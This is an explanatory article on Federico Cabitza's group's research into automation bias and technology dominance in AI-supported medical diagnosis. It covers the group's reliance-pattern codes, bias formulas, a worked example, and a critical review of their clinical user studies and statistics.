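# Federico Cabitza on automation bias and measuring technology dominance in AI-supported decisions

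## Who Cabitza is and what he means by technology dominance

Federico Cabitza is a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca who studies how advice from artificial intelligence (AI) changes people's decisions, mostly those of doctors. A doctor reads a scan or a heart trace, sees a computer's diagnosis, and then decides which diagnosis to keep. The computer's advice can save the doctor from a mistake, but it can also lead the doctor to abandon a correct answer. Cabitza's group calls this effect technology dominance, and in 2023 it proposed a way to measure both the harm and the benefit.

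Cabitza trained as a computer engineer and received a doctorate in computer science in 2007. His staff profile at the University of Milan-Bicocca lists his interests as the evaluation of AI in clinical settings and, in particular, automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong. He runs a laboratory there on uncertainty, decisions and interaction. Since 2016 he has also worked with several hospitals, including Galeazzi-Sant'Ambrogio in Milan, where he is formally affiliated and where the group found some of the radiologists for its experiments. He consults for Deloitte Italia and for the Italian arm of Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company. His speaker profile for the AI Week conference also names him as director of the digital health centre at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento.

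### The 2017 article in JAMA

In 2017, Cabitza and the physicians Raffaele Rasoini and Gian Franco Gensini published *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA about what might go wrong when hospitals adopt machine learning, software that learns patterns from past cases. Such software could already detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina with high accuracy, but few studies had compared how patients fared with and without it.

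They listed over-reliance first, along with the loss of skill that may follow. They cited two experiments. In one, 50 readers examined mammograms. When detection software had marked up difficult images, the more skilled readers' sensitivity, the share of real cancers they detected, fell by 14%. In the other, 30 medical residents read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the traces carried a wrong computer diagnosis.

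The article's other arguments concern what the software learns. Its main example is a model that estimated the risk of death for 14,199 patients with pneumonia, to help decide who needed a hospital bed. The model rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk of death than the rest. In the records, 5.4% of the asthma patients died, compared with 11.3% of the others, but only because the hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The model had no information about that practice, so a doctor who followed its rating might have sent home the people who most needed treatment. The researchers traced the cause because one of the models they were comparing had rules they could read, unlike the more opaque ones.

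Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini added that the diagnoses used to train and test these systems are uncertain, since experts often disagree about what they see. They concluded that a system's makers should have to show a clinically important improvement over usual care, and that hospitals should not adopt a system because of its accuracy scores alone.

McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) replied in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* that the concerns might be fair but were not specific to machine learning. They had a point about over-reliance, since the ECG experiment dates from 2003, but that hardly weakens the warning. If people rely too heavily on computer advice of any kind, decades of research on older machines is relevant to AI too, and Cabitza's later work draws on two strands of that research.

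### Automation bias and the theory of technology dominance

The term automation bias comes from studies of pilots. In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and a checklist that wrongly told them to shut down the healthy engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied when the checklist was automated and 25% when it was a traditional one. In a later cockpit study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people stop checking because a machine appears to be doing it for them. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction, and an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert.

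An experiment with 80 students shows both. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how the students flew a simplified flight simulator, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions.

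Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it. The aid was right most of the time, and its help on the ordinary events outweighed the errors it caused. Both measures are needed, because the errors alone would make the aid look harmful and the total alone would hide them.

Cabitza's group uses the term "automation bias" more narrowly than the aviation researchers did. Pilots can find evidence against the machine on the instrument panel, but in diagnosis the best evidence available may be the doctor's own first reading, so the group counts automation bias when a doctor gives up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that medical researchers had already counted such cases as "negative consultations". These cases are easy to count, but the narrower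 definition leaves out omission errors and the reasons behind a change of mind. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at the contrary evidence from people who look at it and defer to the machine anyway, but the two groups look the same in a record of answers.

The term "dominance" comes from accounting research. Large audit firms enthusiastically adopted expert systems, programs that encode specialists' knowledge, in the 1980s but had almost entirely abandoned them about a decade later. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton published the theory of technology dominance in 1998 to explain why, and to predict when such systems would help. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) restates the theory's eight propositions.

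Four of the propositions are about reliance, which is a precondition for dominance in the theory. Among people with low to moderate experience of a task, those with the least experience rely most on the aid. People with more experience rely on it when the task is hard, when they know the aid well and when it works through the problem much as they would. Two other propositions are about decision quality. A novice paired with an expert system is more likely to decide badly, because the novice cannot tell whether the system's answer is reasonable. An expert decides better when paired with an equally expert system. According to the last two propositions, long use erodes individuals' skills and slows the growth of knowledge in their profession.

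Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004), in *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision-makers' judgments*, found, as predicted, that decision aids made novices' judgments more biased and experts' judgments less biased. But inexperience does not always go with over-reliance. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

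### The argument of the 2023 paper

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023) brought the two ideas together. Cabitza and Andrea Campagner, the joint first authors, wrote it with Riccardo Angius, Chiara Natali and Carlo Reverberi and presented it at CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. The paper defines technology dominance as "the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgment and decisions".

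Arnold and Sutton's propositions about dominance are mostly warnings. The CHI paper makes the term neutral by giving it a negative and a positive part. The negative part is automation bias. The positive part is algorithm appreciation, which here means giving up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one. (Other researchers use "algorithm appreciation" for a general preference for a computer's advice over a person's, whether or not the advice is any good.)

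Many earlier studies measured reliance by how often the person's final answer matched the AI's. This doesn't measure either part of dominance, because the person may have held the same view before seeing the advice. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports two of the group's own experiments in which doctors' final answers matched the AI's at almost the same rate, on 71% of knee scans in one and 72% of spine X-rays in the other. But the doctors changed their answers in 6% of cases in the first experiment and 24% in the second.

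The remedy is to record the doctor's answer before they see the AI's advice. Each case then yields three answers: the doctor's first answer, the AI's advice and the doctor's final answer. Scoring each as right (1) or wrong (0) gives one of eight three-digit codes, which the group calls reliance patterns. Earlier measures by Schemmer and colleagues used only the four in which the doctor and the AI initially disagree.

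Suppose a radiologist is reading a knee scan and the ligament is torn, so "torn" is the right answer and "intact" is the wrong one. The table shows every possible outcome, with the labels and associated biases given by Campagner and colleagues.

| Code | Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Doctor's final answer | Label in the paper | Associated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Intact | Intact | Intact | Detrimental reliance | Automation complacency |
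| 001 | Intact | Intact | Torn | Beneficial under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 010 | Intact | Torn | Intact | Detrimental self-reliance | Self-anchoring bias |
| 011 | Intact | Torn | Torn | Beneficial over-reliance | Algorithm appreciation |
| 100 | Torn | Intact | Intact | Detrimental over-reliance | Automation bias |
| 101 | Torn | Intact | Torn | Beneficial self-reliance | Algorithmic aversion |
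| 110 | Torn | Torn | Intact | Detrimental under-reliance | Extreme algorithmic aversion |
| 111 | Torn | Torn | Torn | Beneficial reliance | Confirmation bias (in later cases) |

Automation bias is 100 and algorithm appreciation is 011. In the other two patterns where the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor keeps the original answer, which is correct in 101 and wrong in 010. The group calls 010 self-anchoring bias. Simply counting how often the final answer matches the AI's mixes different outcomes, because matches occur in 011, where the doctor corrects an error after the AI's advice, in 100, where the advice leads the doctor into one, and in 000 and 111, where the doctor never changes an answer.

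The labels are confusing. Over-reliance normally means relying on something more than it deserves, yet "beneficial over-reliance" describes a doctor who took correct advice and corrected a mistake. The biases in the last column can also mislead, because a doctor who rejects wrong advice (101) may have no aversion to algorithms and may just have read the scan well. The codes avoid both problems, so they replace the labels from here on.

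The codes work only if the question has two possible answers and somebody knows which one is right. The second condition is hard to meet, as Cabitza argued in 2017, because experts often disagree over a diagnosis. A code also records the order of events but not their cause. A radiologist who looks at the same scan twice might have noticed the tear the second time even without the AI, and the case would still count as 011.

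Only some procedures produce the full three-digit code. A human-first protocol supplies all three digits because the doctor records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The group used this protocol in the knee and spine studies.

In an AI-first protocol, the doctor sees the AI's advice before giving any answer. The first digit is then missing, so nobody can tell 100 from 000, or 011 from 111.

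### From dominance to influence

By 2026 the group had made "influence" its central term. The change is partly one of name, since the CHI paper had already defined dominance as a kind of influence. Campagner and colleagues reserve "dominance" for how often people change their answers after seeing the advice, and whether those changes are for the better or worse. Their definition of influence also covers changes in how a person feels about a decision, including their confidence in it.

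That includes cases that a count of changed answers would miss. A radiologist who reads "torn", sees the AI agree and becomes surer of the diagnosis is coded 111. The answer hasn't changed, but the advice has had an effect. The advice also affects a radiologist who wrongly reads "intact", gets the same wrong answer from the AI and becomes less sure. The group's score for appropriate reliance, which rewards following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, counts both shifts as good outcomes. This is generous in the second case, because the recorded diagnosis is still wrong, although doubt might prompt the radiologist to ask for another opinion.

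The newer framework also corrects for chance. A doctor who ignored the AI would still sometimes appear to rely on it well, for example by keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. Campagner and colleagues estimate how much apparently good reliance would occur if the doctor's answers and the AI's were unrelated, and they count only the reliance above that level.

They also distinguish influence from persuasion. They say persuasion requires an intention to bring someone round to a particular view, whereas a diagnostic aid can influence a doctor even if nobody designed it to win agreement. They do not keep to this distinction throughout the paper, and introduce one of their measures, the Influence Index, as showing "how persuasive the AI support is".

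The purpose of measuring has also shifted. Campagner and colleagues want hospitals and designers to use the results to choose a form of AI support for each kind of user, so that a trainee and a specialist might get different versions of the same system. Arnold and Sutton made a similar point about auditors in 1998, arguing that the benefit of a decision aid depends on how well it matches the user's expertise.

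## How to run a study and calculate dominance

To match a form of AI support to its users, a hospital first needs to know how each form changes their decisions. Cabitza's group measures this in simulated diagnostic sessions that follow the human-first protocol.

### The procedure

Researchers start by choosing cases with a known right answer. The cases should be hard enough that doctors get some wrong, because otherwise the AI has no errors to correct. In *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe how a radiologist picked 120 challenging MRI scans for the knee study and a cardiologist picked 20 ECGs (heart traces) for another. Without help, participants were right on 79% of the scans and 56% of the ECGs.

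The researchers then decide how often the AI will be wrong. In most of the group's studies they simulate the AI, so they can set its accuracy in advance. They chose 80% for the knee scans and 70% for the ECGs. The spine X-ray study instead used a trained neural network that was right 78% of the time.

Automation bias is easier to measure with an AI that is often wrong, because the bias can only show up when the AI is wrong and the doctor was initially right. Suppose a study collects 200 decisions, and doctors start out right in 60% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. An AI with 75% accuracy gives wrong advice 50 times, which leaves about 30 chances to observe automation bias, while an AI with 95% accuracy leaves about six. However, any gain or loss in accuracy the study finds applies only to an AI with that error rate, and doctors who notice frequent mistakes may trust the AI less than they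 would trust a better one.

The choice of participants matters too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Cabitza's group recruits clinicians: 12 radiologists for the knee study, 21 medical professionals for the ECGs, seven orthopaedists for the spine X-rays, and 274 specialists and trainees for a study of endoscopy videos, which show the inside of the gut.

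Each doctor works through a set of cases in an online questionnaire. For each case, the doctor records a diagnosis and usually a confidence rating, often on a scale from 1 to 6. The doctor then sees the AI's diagnosis and records a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. The researchers mark all three diagnoses as right or wrong and count how often each combination occurs. They need the confidence ratings only for the appropriate reliance score.

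Some studies add a step. In the ECG study, participants gave a second answer after seeing the AI's diagnosis and a third after reading an explanation of it. The researchers could then separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In the endoscopy study, participants watched each clip a second time with the AI's arrows and circles on it. Seeing a clip again can change an answer even without the AI's marks, so a stricter design would also replay some clips without them.

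### For and against recording a first answer

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, agree with Cabitza's group that a study of reliance needs to record each person's answer before they see the AI's advice, since they might have given the same answer without it. Most researchers now accept this. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected answers both before and after the advice and four used an AI-first protocol, with some using both methods.

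But committing to an answer may itself make people cling to it. Fogliato (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared radiology sessions that showed the AI's findings at the start with sessions that showed them only after the participant had recorded a provisional answer. Participants who had already recorded an answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

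If that effect is general, the human-first protocol makes self-anchoring bias look worse, and automation bias look milder, than they would be in a hospital where doctors see the AI's answer from the start. Cabitza's group reasonably presents the protocol as a way to measure the AI's influence, not as a recommended way of working, but the distortion remains. Researchers could estimate its size by showing a second group of doctors the advice immediately and comparing the two groups' final accuracy, although they still wouldn't know the second group's reliance patterns.

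### Three formulas

Let N be the total number of decisions and n100 the number that follow pattern 100, and likewise for the other codes. The odds of a pattern are the number of decisions that fit it divided by the number that don't. Automation bias is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of 100, where the doctor gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, with the odds of 101, where the doctor keeps the right answer:

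Automation bias = [n100 / (N − n100)] × [(N − n101) / n101]

Self-anchoring bias applies the same idea to cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right. It compares the odds of 010, where the doctor keeps the wrong answer, with the odds of 011, where the doctor accepts the correction:

Self-anchoring bias = [n010 / (N − n010)] × [(N − n011) / n011]

Decision impact ignores the patterns and compares error rates. The unaided error is the share of first answers that are wrong, and the aided error is the share of final answers that are wrong:

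Decision impact = [(1 − aided error) / aided error] × [unaided error / (1 − unaided error)]

A high score is bad on the two bias measures but good on decision impact, where a score above 1 means that doctors made fewer errors after seeing the advice. Cabitza and colleagues report the two bias scores as logarithms, so a score of 1 appears as 0 in their results and a score below 1 appears as a negative number.

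### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten radiologists each read the same 20 knee scans, which makes 200 decisions. The AI is right on 15 scans and wrong on five.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer wrong | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 (000) | 4 (001) |
| Wrong | Right | 24 (010) | 16 (011) |
| Right | Wrong | 8 (100) | 22 (101) |
| Right | Right | 4 (110) | 106 (111) |

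The first answer is right in 140 of the 200 decisions and the final answer in 148, so accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. The three scores are:

Automation bias = (8 / 192) × (178 / 22) ≈ 0.34

Self-anchoring bias = (24 / 176) × (184 / 16) ≈ 1.57

Decision impact = (0.74 / 0.26) × (0.30 / 0.70) ≈ 1.22

When the AI wrongly contradicted a right answer, the radiologists kept their answer 22 times and changed it 8 times. When it correctly contradicted a wrong answer, they kept their answer 24 times and changed it 16 times. These radiologists would therefore gain more from accepting good advice than from resisting bad advice.

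Errors fell from 60 to 52, or by 13%. The decision impact of 1.22 looks like a larger drop, of 22%, because it compares odds rather than error rates.

The radiologists changed their answer in 32 decisions, or 16%, correcting an error in 20 and introducing one in 12. They switched to the AI's answer in only 24 decisions, or 12%, and away from it in the other eight. The final answers matched the AI's in 73% of decisions, but the first answers had already matched in 65%.

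Campagner and colleagues produced their results with an online tool that the group built, and they have also released its Python code. The tool does these calculations, counting the reliance patterns, and draws charts of the AI's effect on users' decisions. *Suggested Readings*, a workshop reading list, describes it as open access.

### Schemmer's measures on the same data

Schemmer and colleagues use two fractions instead of odds ratios. Relative self-reliance is the share of decisions in which the person kept the right answer, among those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. In the example, that is 22 out of 30, or 73%. Relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. That is 16 out of 40, or 40%.

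These fractions are more widely used. Raees and Papangelis counted ten experiments that followed Schemmer's approach and two that followed the dominance approach.

They are also easier to interpret. If the radiologists kept 22 of the 30 right answers that the AI contradicted, they lost eight, or 27%. An automation bias score of 0.34 doesn't make that substantial loss obvious. Campagner and colleagues write that a score below or close to 1 gives no significant indication of automation bias. But the score is 1 when n100 equals n101, which means that wrong advice has overturned half of the right answers it contradicted. If the radiologists had lost 14 of the 30, or 47%, the score would still be only 0.87.

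A score below 1 therefore means only that people resist wrong advice more often than they follow it, and wrong advice may still have misled some of them. Each of the eight losses in the example is a case of automation bias by the group's definition. Whether eight is too many depends on what happens to a patient whose torn ligament goes undiagnosed.

Campagner and colleagues have a fair criticism of the single score that Schemmer and colleagues build from the two fractions. The score is 1 if both fractions are perfect and 0 otherwise, so it cannot show which of two imperfect systems is better. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the fractions separately.

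### How certain the scores are

The automation bias score has no finite value when relative self-reliance is 0. In that case nobody ever keeps a right answer against wrong advice, so n101 is 0 and the formula divides by zero. This can matter in a small study, where n101 may well be 0. Campagner and colleagues are right that the score is 0 when relative self-reliance is 1, but they are wrong that it equals 1 if and only if relative self-reliance is 0. As the example shows, a score of 1 corresponds to a relative self-reliance of one half.

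Their other claim is that the score can be more precise than relative self-reliance because it uses all N decisions, whereas relative self-reliance uses only those in which the person was right and the AI wrong. The group's own method for estimating uncertainty makes it possible to check this. Cabitza and colleagues approximate the variance of the logarithm of an odds ratio by adding up one divided by each of the four counts in it. (The variance measures how much an estimate would vary from one repetition of the study to the next.) For automation bias in the example, that gives:

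1/8 + 1/192 + 1/22 + 1/178 ≈ 0.181

The 8 and the 22 account for 0.170 of this total, or 94%. If the score were just the ratio of 8 to 22, which uses only 30 decisions, its variance would be 0.170. Including the other 170 decisions makes the variance slightly larger. Those decisions contain almost no information about how people respond to wrong advice when their initial answer was right, so a large N can give a false sense of precision.

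Easy scans can change the automation bias score even when radiologists respond to wrong advice exactly as before. If the radiologists read enough easy scans to add 800 decisions in which both they and the AI were right throughout, the score would rise from 0.34 to 0.36. Schemmer's fractions would stay the same.

With a variance of 0.181, the score's 95% interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 0.78. Intervals can be much wider in real studies when researchers divide participants into small groups. In the knee study, radiologists with low confidence who saw explanations had an automation bias score of 0.58, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.68, so the data are compatible with anything from almost never following wrong advice to usually following it.

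Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every decision as independent. One radiologist's answers tend to resemble each other, and so do different radiologists' answers to the same scan. In the example, all 30 chances to observe automation bias come from five scans. A single scan with a very plausible wrong diagnosis, or two especially trusting radiologists, could account for all eight losses.

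Cabitza and colleagues allowed for part of this problem when they calculated percentages. They assumed a correlation of 0.75 between answers from the same reader, which multiplies the variance by four. But they used the standard approximation for the odds ratios, without that correction. In the example, the correction would widen the interval for automation bias to between 0.06 and 1.79, and we could no longer rule out that wrong advice usually prevails. A better analysis would use a statistical model that allows for differences between readers and between cases.

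The rise in accuracy from 70% to 74% is also uncertain, since it comes from 20 changes for the better and 12 for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five, even if the decisions were independent.

### Which tasks the method fits

The method requires the doctor and the AI to answer the same question, such as whether a ligament is torn. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that much of the AI in healthcare doesn't work that way. It may instead retrieve information, forecast how a patient will fare, or help a team coordinate. More participants and better statistics would not help in these cases, because there is no pair of answers to compare.

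They also object that clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it and do something else, rather than simply accept or reject it. Even a wrong diagnosis might lead a doctor to order a test that improves the patient's care. An experiment that records only diagnoses would count the doctor's acceptance of the wrong answer as harm and leave out the test.

The group's endoscopy study comes close to this limit. In one of its three tasks, participants rated the severity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, on a numerical scale. To use the three-digit codes, researchers have to mark each rating as simply right or wrong, so they lose the information about how far off it was.

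Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance for tasks that suit them, but they want experiments to resemble clinical work more closely. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient. Somebody would then have to judge the texts written before and after the advice, and a partly right diagnosis doesn't fit any of the eight codes.

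## What the user studies found: following bad advice and ignoring good advice

The group's evidence comes mainly from four sets of studies, all of which used the human-first protocol.

| Study | Participants | Task | Cases | AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 12 radiologists | Detect ligament damage or other abnormalities | 120 scans | 80% |
| ECG | 21 cardiology residents and specialists | Diagnose the heart trace | 20 traces | 70% |
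| Spinal X-ray | 7 orthopaedists | Detect fractures | 12 images | 78% |
| Endoscopy | 274 specialists and trainees | Detect bleeding or inflamed lesions, rate ulcerative colitis | Up to 90 videos | 80% |

The images and traces came from real patients, but the participants were not treating anyone, and most of the AI systems were simulated. The endoscopy study is by far the largest, with about 12,000 pairs of answers, so any total across the four studies mostly reflects endoscopy.

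*Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) describes two features of the ECG study that affect its results. The AI was right on the first five traces, so participants saw only good advice before they saw any bad advice. Participants also typed their diagnoses as free text, so a doctor and the AI could both be wrong but name different conditions, a difference the three-digit codes cannot record.

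### Results of the four studies

Campagner and colleagues report the scores in the next table. The last two columns convert the bias scores into approximate percentages. For example, an automation bias score of 0.25 means that doctors gave up about one right answer for every four they kept, or about 20% of the right answers they started with. In the worked example in the previous section, this conversion is off by about one percentage point.

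| Study | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Decision impact | Right answers lost to wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.02 | 6.94 | 1.06 | 2% | 87% |
| ECG | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.61 | 23% | 49% |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.19 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 16% | 17% |
| Endoscopy | 0.21 | 1.90 | 1.21 | 17% | 66% |

Accuracy rose in all four studies, by about one percentage point for the radiologists in the MRI study and about nine for the orthopaedists in the X-ray study. When the AI correctly contradicted them, the radiologists kept their wrong answer about seven times in eight, and the orthopaedists about one time in six.

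The overall automation bias score of 0.02 for the MRI study is probably too low. Campagner and colleagues also split the radiologists by expertise, confidence and skill, and those subgroups scored from 0.03 to 0.58. An overall score should fall within the range of its subgroups. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza and colleagues give a figure for the same study that corresponds to 0.12, or about 11% of right answers lost. That is still low, but it fits the subgroup scores better.

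Differences in skill do not explain the contrast. The radiologists were right on 79% of scans without help, and the orthopaedists' results imply that they started at about the same level, so both groups were about as accurate as the AI that advised them. The orthopaedists still reached about 88% with advice from an AI that was right 78% of the time, because they accepted most of its good advice and rejected most of its bad advice. Cabitza calls such a gain from a less accurate adviser the "spur effect".

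The result would be impressive if it held up, but it comes from seven people and 12 images. An AI with 78% accuracy is wrong on about three images out of 12, so nearly everything the study shows about bad advice depends on how convincing those few mistakes were. In the X-ray study in *Calibrating Reliance*, the interval for the share of wrong answers that orthopaedists kept runs from 9% to 43%, even before allowing for the similarity between one reader's answers. The subgroups are smaller still. Campagner and colleagues leave blank the two specialist scores that depend on the spread between readers, probably because there was only one specialist.

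For the MRI study, Campagner and colleagues recommend an information campaign to make radiologists more aware of what the technology can do. They argue that a radiologist needs to read only 19 scans with the AI to avoid one error. But a gain of one percentage point means one fewer error in about 100 scans. The formula behind the figure of 19 starts by dividing the gain by the spread in accuracy between readers, so a small gain can look impressive when the readers are similarly skilled.

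The campaign might not help much either. Suppose a radiologist who is right 79% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a question with two possible answers, the AI will be right in about 52% of these disagreements, so always deferring to it would be hardly better than never deferring. To gain more, the radiologists would have to recognise which advice was good, and trusting the AI more would not help them do that.

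### The pooled analysis

Cabitza and colleagues combined the four studies in *Calibrating Reliance*, counting the three endoscopy tasks separately, which gave six sets of results. When the AI's advice differed from their first answer, participants kept that answer 72% of the time. Their accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points (interval 1.9 to 5.1). The abstract gives the gain as 2 points, with no explanation of the difference.

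The pooled bias scores also differ within the paper. As logarithms, automation bias is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table, and self-anchoring bias is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table. Again there is no explanation. Converted into percentages, the two versions are fairly close:

| | From the text | From the table |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 14% | 18% |
| Wrong answers kept despite correct advice | 64% | 67% |

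In these studies, clinicians ignored good advice much more often than bad advice misled them. This is the group's central finding, and it holds despite the inconsistencies. Recalculating the averages from the table's six rows, using the paper's stated statistical method, gives an interval of 14% to 21% for right answers lost and 46% to 76% for wrong answers kept. The second interval is wide because the X-ray study found the opposite of most of the others.

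A general reluctance to change one's mind would produce much the same pattern. If participants had switched to the AI's answer in a random 28% of their disagreements with it, they would have lost 28% of their right answers and kept 72% of their wrong ones. They did somewhat better, accepting roughly a third of the good advice and a sixth of the bad. So they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they still rejected most of the good advice.

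The human-first protocol may also exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of error, since recording an answer can make people cling to it.

### Who followed the advice

The clearest exception was the less experienced ECG readers, whom the papers call novices. When they saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, their automation bias score was 0.62 (interval 0.26 to 1.48). This means they gave up about 38% of the right answers that wrong advice contradicted, although the true figure could plausibly be from 21% to 60%. The experts gave up about 12%. The novices also accepted about two-thirds of the AI's corrections, while the experts accepted only about a fifth.

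The novices benefited more overall. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* reports that their accuracy rose from 45% before the advice to 63% after it, while the experts' accuracy rose from 66% to 68%. The AI was right on 70% of the traces, so the novices would have done even better if they had copied every diagnosis it gave.

These results support one part of Arnold and Sutton's theory and count against another. The least experienced people relied most on the aid, as the theory predicts. But Arnold and Sutton also predicted that an expert system would harm novices' decisions and improve experts', and here the novices improved a great deal and the experts hardly at all. Wrong advice did mislead the novices, but the AI was so much more accurate than they were that it corrected more of their errors than it caused.

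The novice group probably contained only about a dozen people, who saw wrong advice on just six traces. The difference was much smaller in the larger endoscopy comparison. Trainees there lost about 22% of their right answers because of wrong advice and specialists about 17%, and the two groups' accuracy improved by almost the same amount. In the X-ray study, residents changed 31% of their answers and sub-specialists 18%, and the residents improved more.

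Low confidence may have a similar effect to inexperience. The only MRI subgroup without clear self-anchoring bias was radiologists with below-average confidence who saw advice without explanations. Their score was 1.48, but the interval of 0.26 to 8.60 is too wide to support any conclusion. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising from such comparisons, because they tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of tests.

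### The score for appropriate reliance

The two bias scores measure different mistakes, so the group also wanted a single number for how well people use advice. Its appropriate reliance score is the share of decisions that count as a good response to the AI:

Appropriate reliance = (n011 + n101 + n001 + n111 with higher confidence + n000 with lower confidence) / N

The first three terms cover cases where the doctor accepted the AI's correction, resisted its mistake, or found the right answer after both the doctor and the AI had been wrong. The other two cover cases where the doctor and the AI agreed throughout, which count only if the doctor's confidence moved in the right direction.

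A doctor who makes a correct diagnosis, sees the AI agree and remains equally confident gets no credit. Someone who began with the highest confidence rating can't get credit, because there is no higher rating to choose. This is a serious problem, since agreement on the right answer is usually the most common outcome.

In the worked example from the previous section, the same diagnoses by the radiologists could score anywhere from 0.21 to 0.82, depending on these confidence ratings. Of the 200 decisions, 42 count whatever happens to confidence, which gives the minimum of 0.21. Another 106 follow pattern 111 and 16 follow pattern 000, and these count only if confidence moves the right way. If it did so in all of them, the score would be 0.82.

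*Calibrating Reliance* nevertheless rates systems by this score. It calls 0.6 or more "excellent" and anything below 0.2 "insufficient", without giving evidence for these cut-offs. The pooled score was 0.28, which is "poor" on this scale.

A second score, appropriate influence, subtracts what chance would produce:

Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

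A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. Campagner and colleagues calculate the chance level by assuming that the doctor's answers are unrelated to the AI's and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. The scores were −0.59 for MRI, −0.22 for X-ray, −0.05 for endoscopy and 0.04 for ECG.

At face value, the negative values mean that the orthopaedists used the advice worse than chance, even though it raised their accuracy by about nine points. The values are probably negative because the calculation doesn't allow for confidence staying the same. It sets the expected success rate at about half for cases of steady agreement, but doctors often give the same confidence rating twice. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that doctors respond badly to advice.

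The missing credit for steady agreement may also explain the largest discrepancy between the two papers. Campagner and colleagues report appropriate reliance of 0.52 in the ECG study, which would be "very good", while *Calibrating Reliance* reports 0.17 for the same study, which would be "insufficient". Neither paper explains the difference. Campagner and colleagues describe confidence ratings in the MRI, X-ray and endoscopy studies but not in the ECG study, and *Calibrating Reliance* analyses confidence in five of its six sets of results.

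If the ECG study had no confidence ratings, the researchers had to decide how to count the cases of agreement. Based on estimates from the published scores, about 22% of decisions by novices who saw plain advice were 011, 5% were 101, and in 57% the novices agreed with the AI throughout. Counting half of the agreements gives 0.56, the score that Campagner and colleagues report for this group. Counting none of them, across the whole study, gives about 0.17. It seems that half of the agreements were counted in one paper and none in the other.

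The endoscopy scores differ similarly, at 0.51 in one paper and 0.26 to 0.35 in the other. Half credit would explain the higher score here too, although participants in that study did rate their confidence. Until the group settles on one method, the score can't be used to compare studies.

### An outside test in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues found a less favourable balance between good and bad changes. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked without help and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a working AI system. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

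To count automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert switched from the right side to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Experts switched from wrong to right with the AI's help in only 29 cases.

The 7% is a share of all assessments, so it is not comparable with the 14% to 18% in the pooled analysis, which is a share of only the right answers that the AI contradicted. Automation bias in the endoscopy study was about 2% by Rosbach and colleagues' measure. The rate may be higher in pathology partly because the AI made substantial errors on about half of the images.

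The two-week gap probably affects the results too. It reduces the influence of the first answer, but experts' estimates also vary over time. An expert who estimates 24% might say 27% two weeks later without any advice, and if the AI was on the same wrong side, the case would count as automation bias. A comparison group that made both estimates without AI would show how often this happens.

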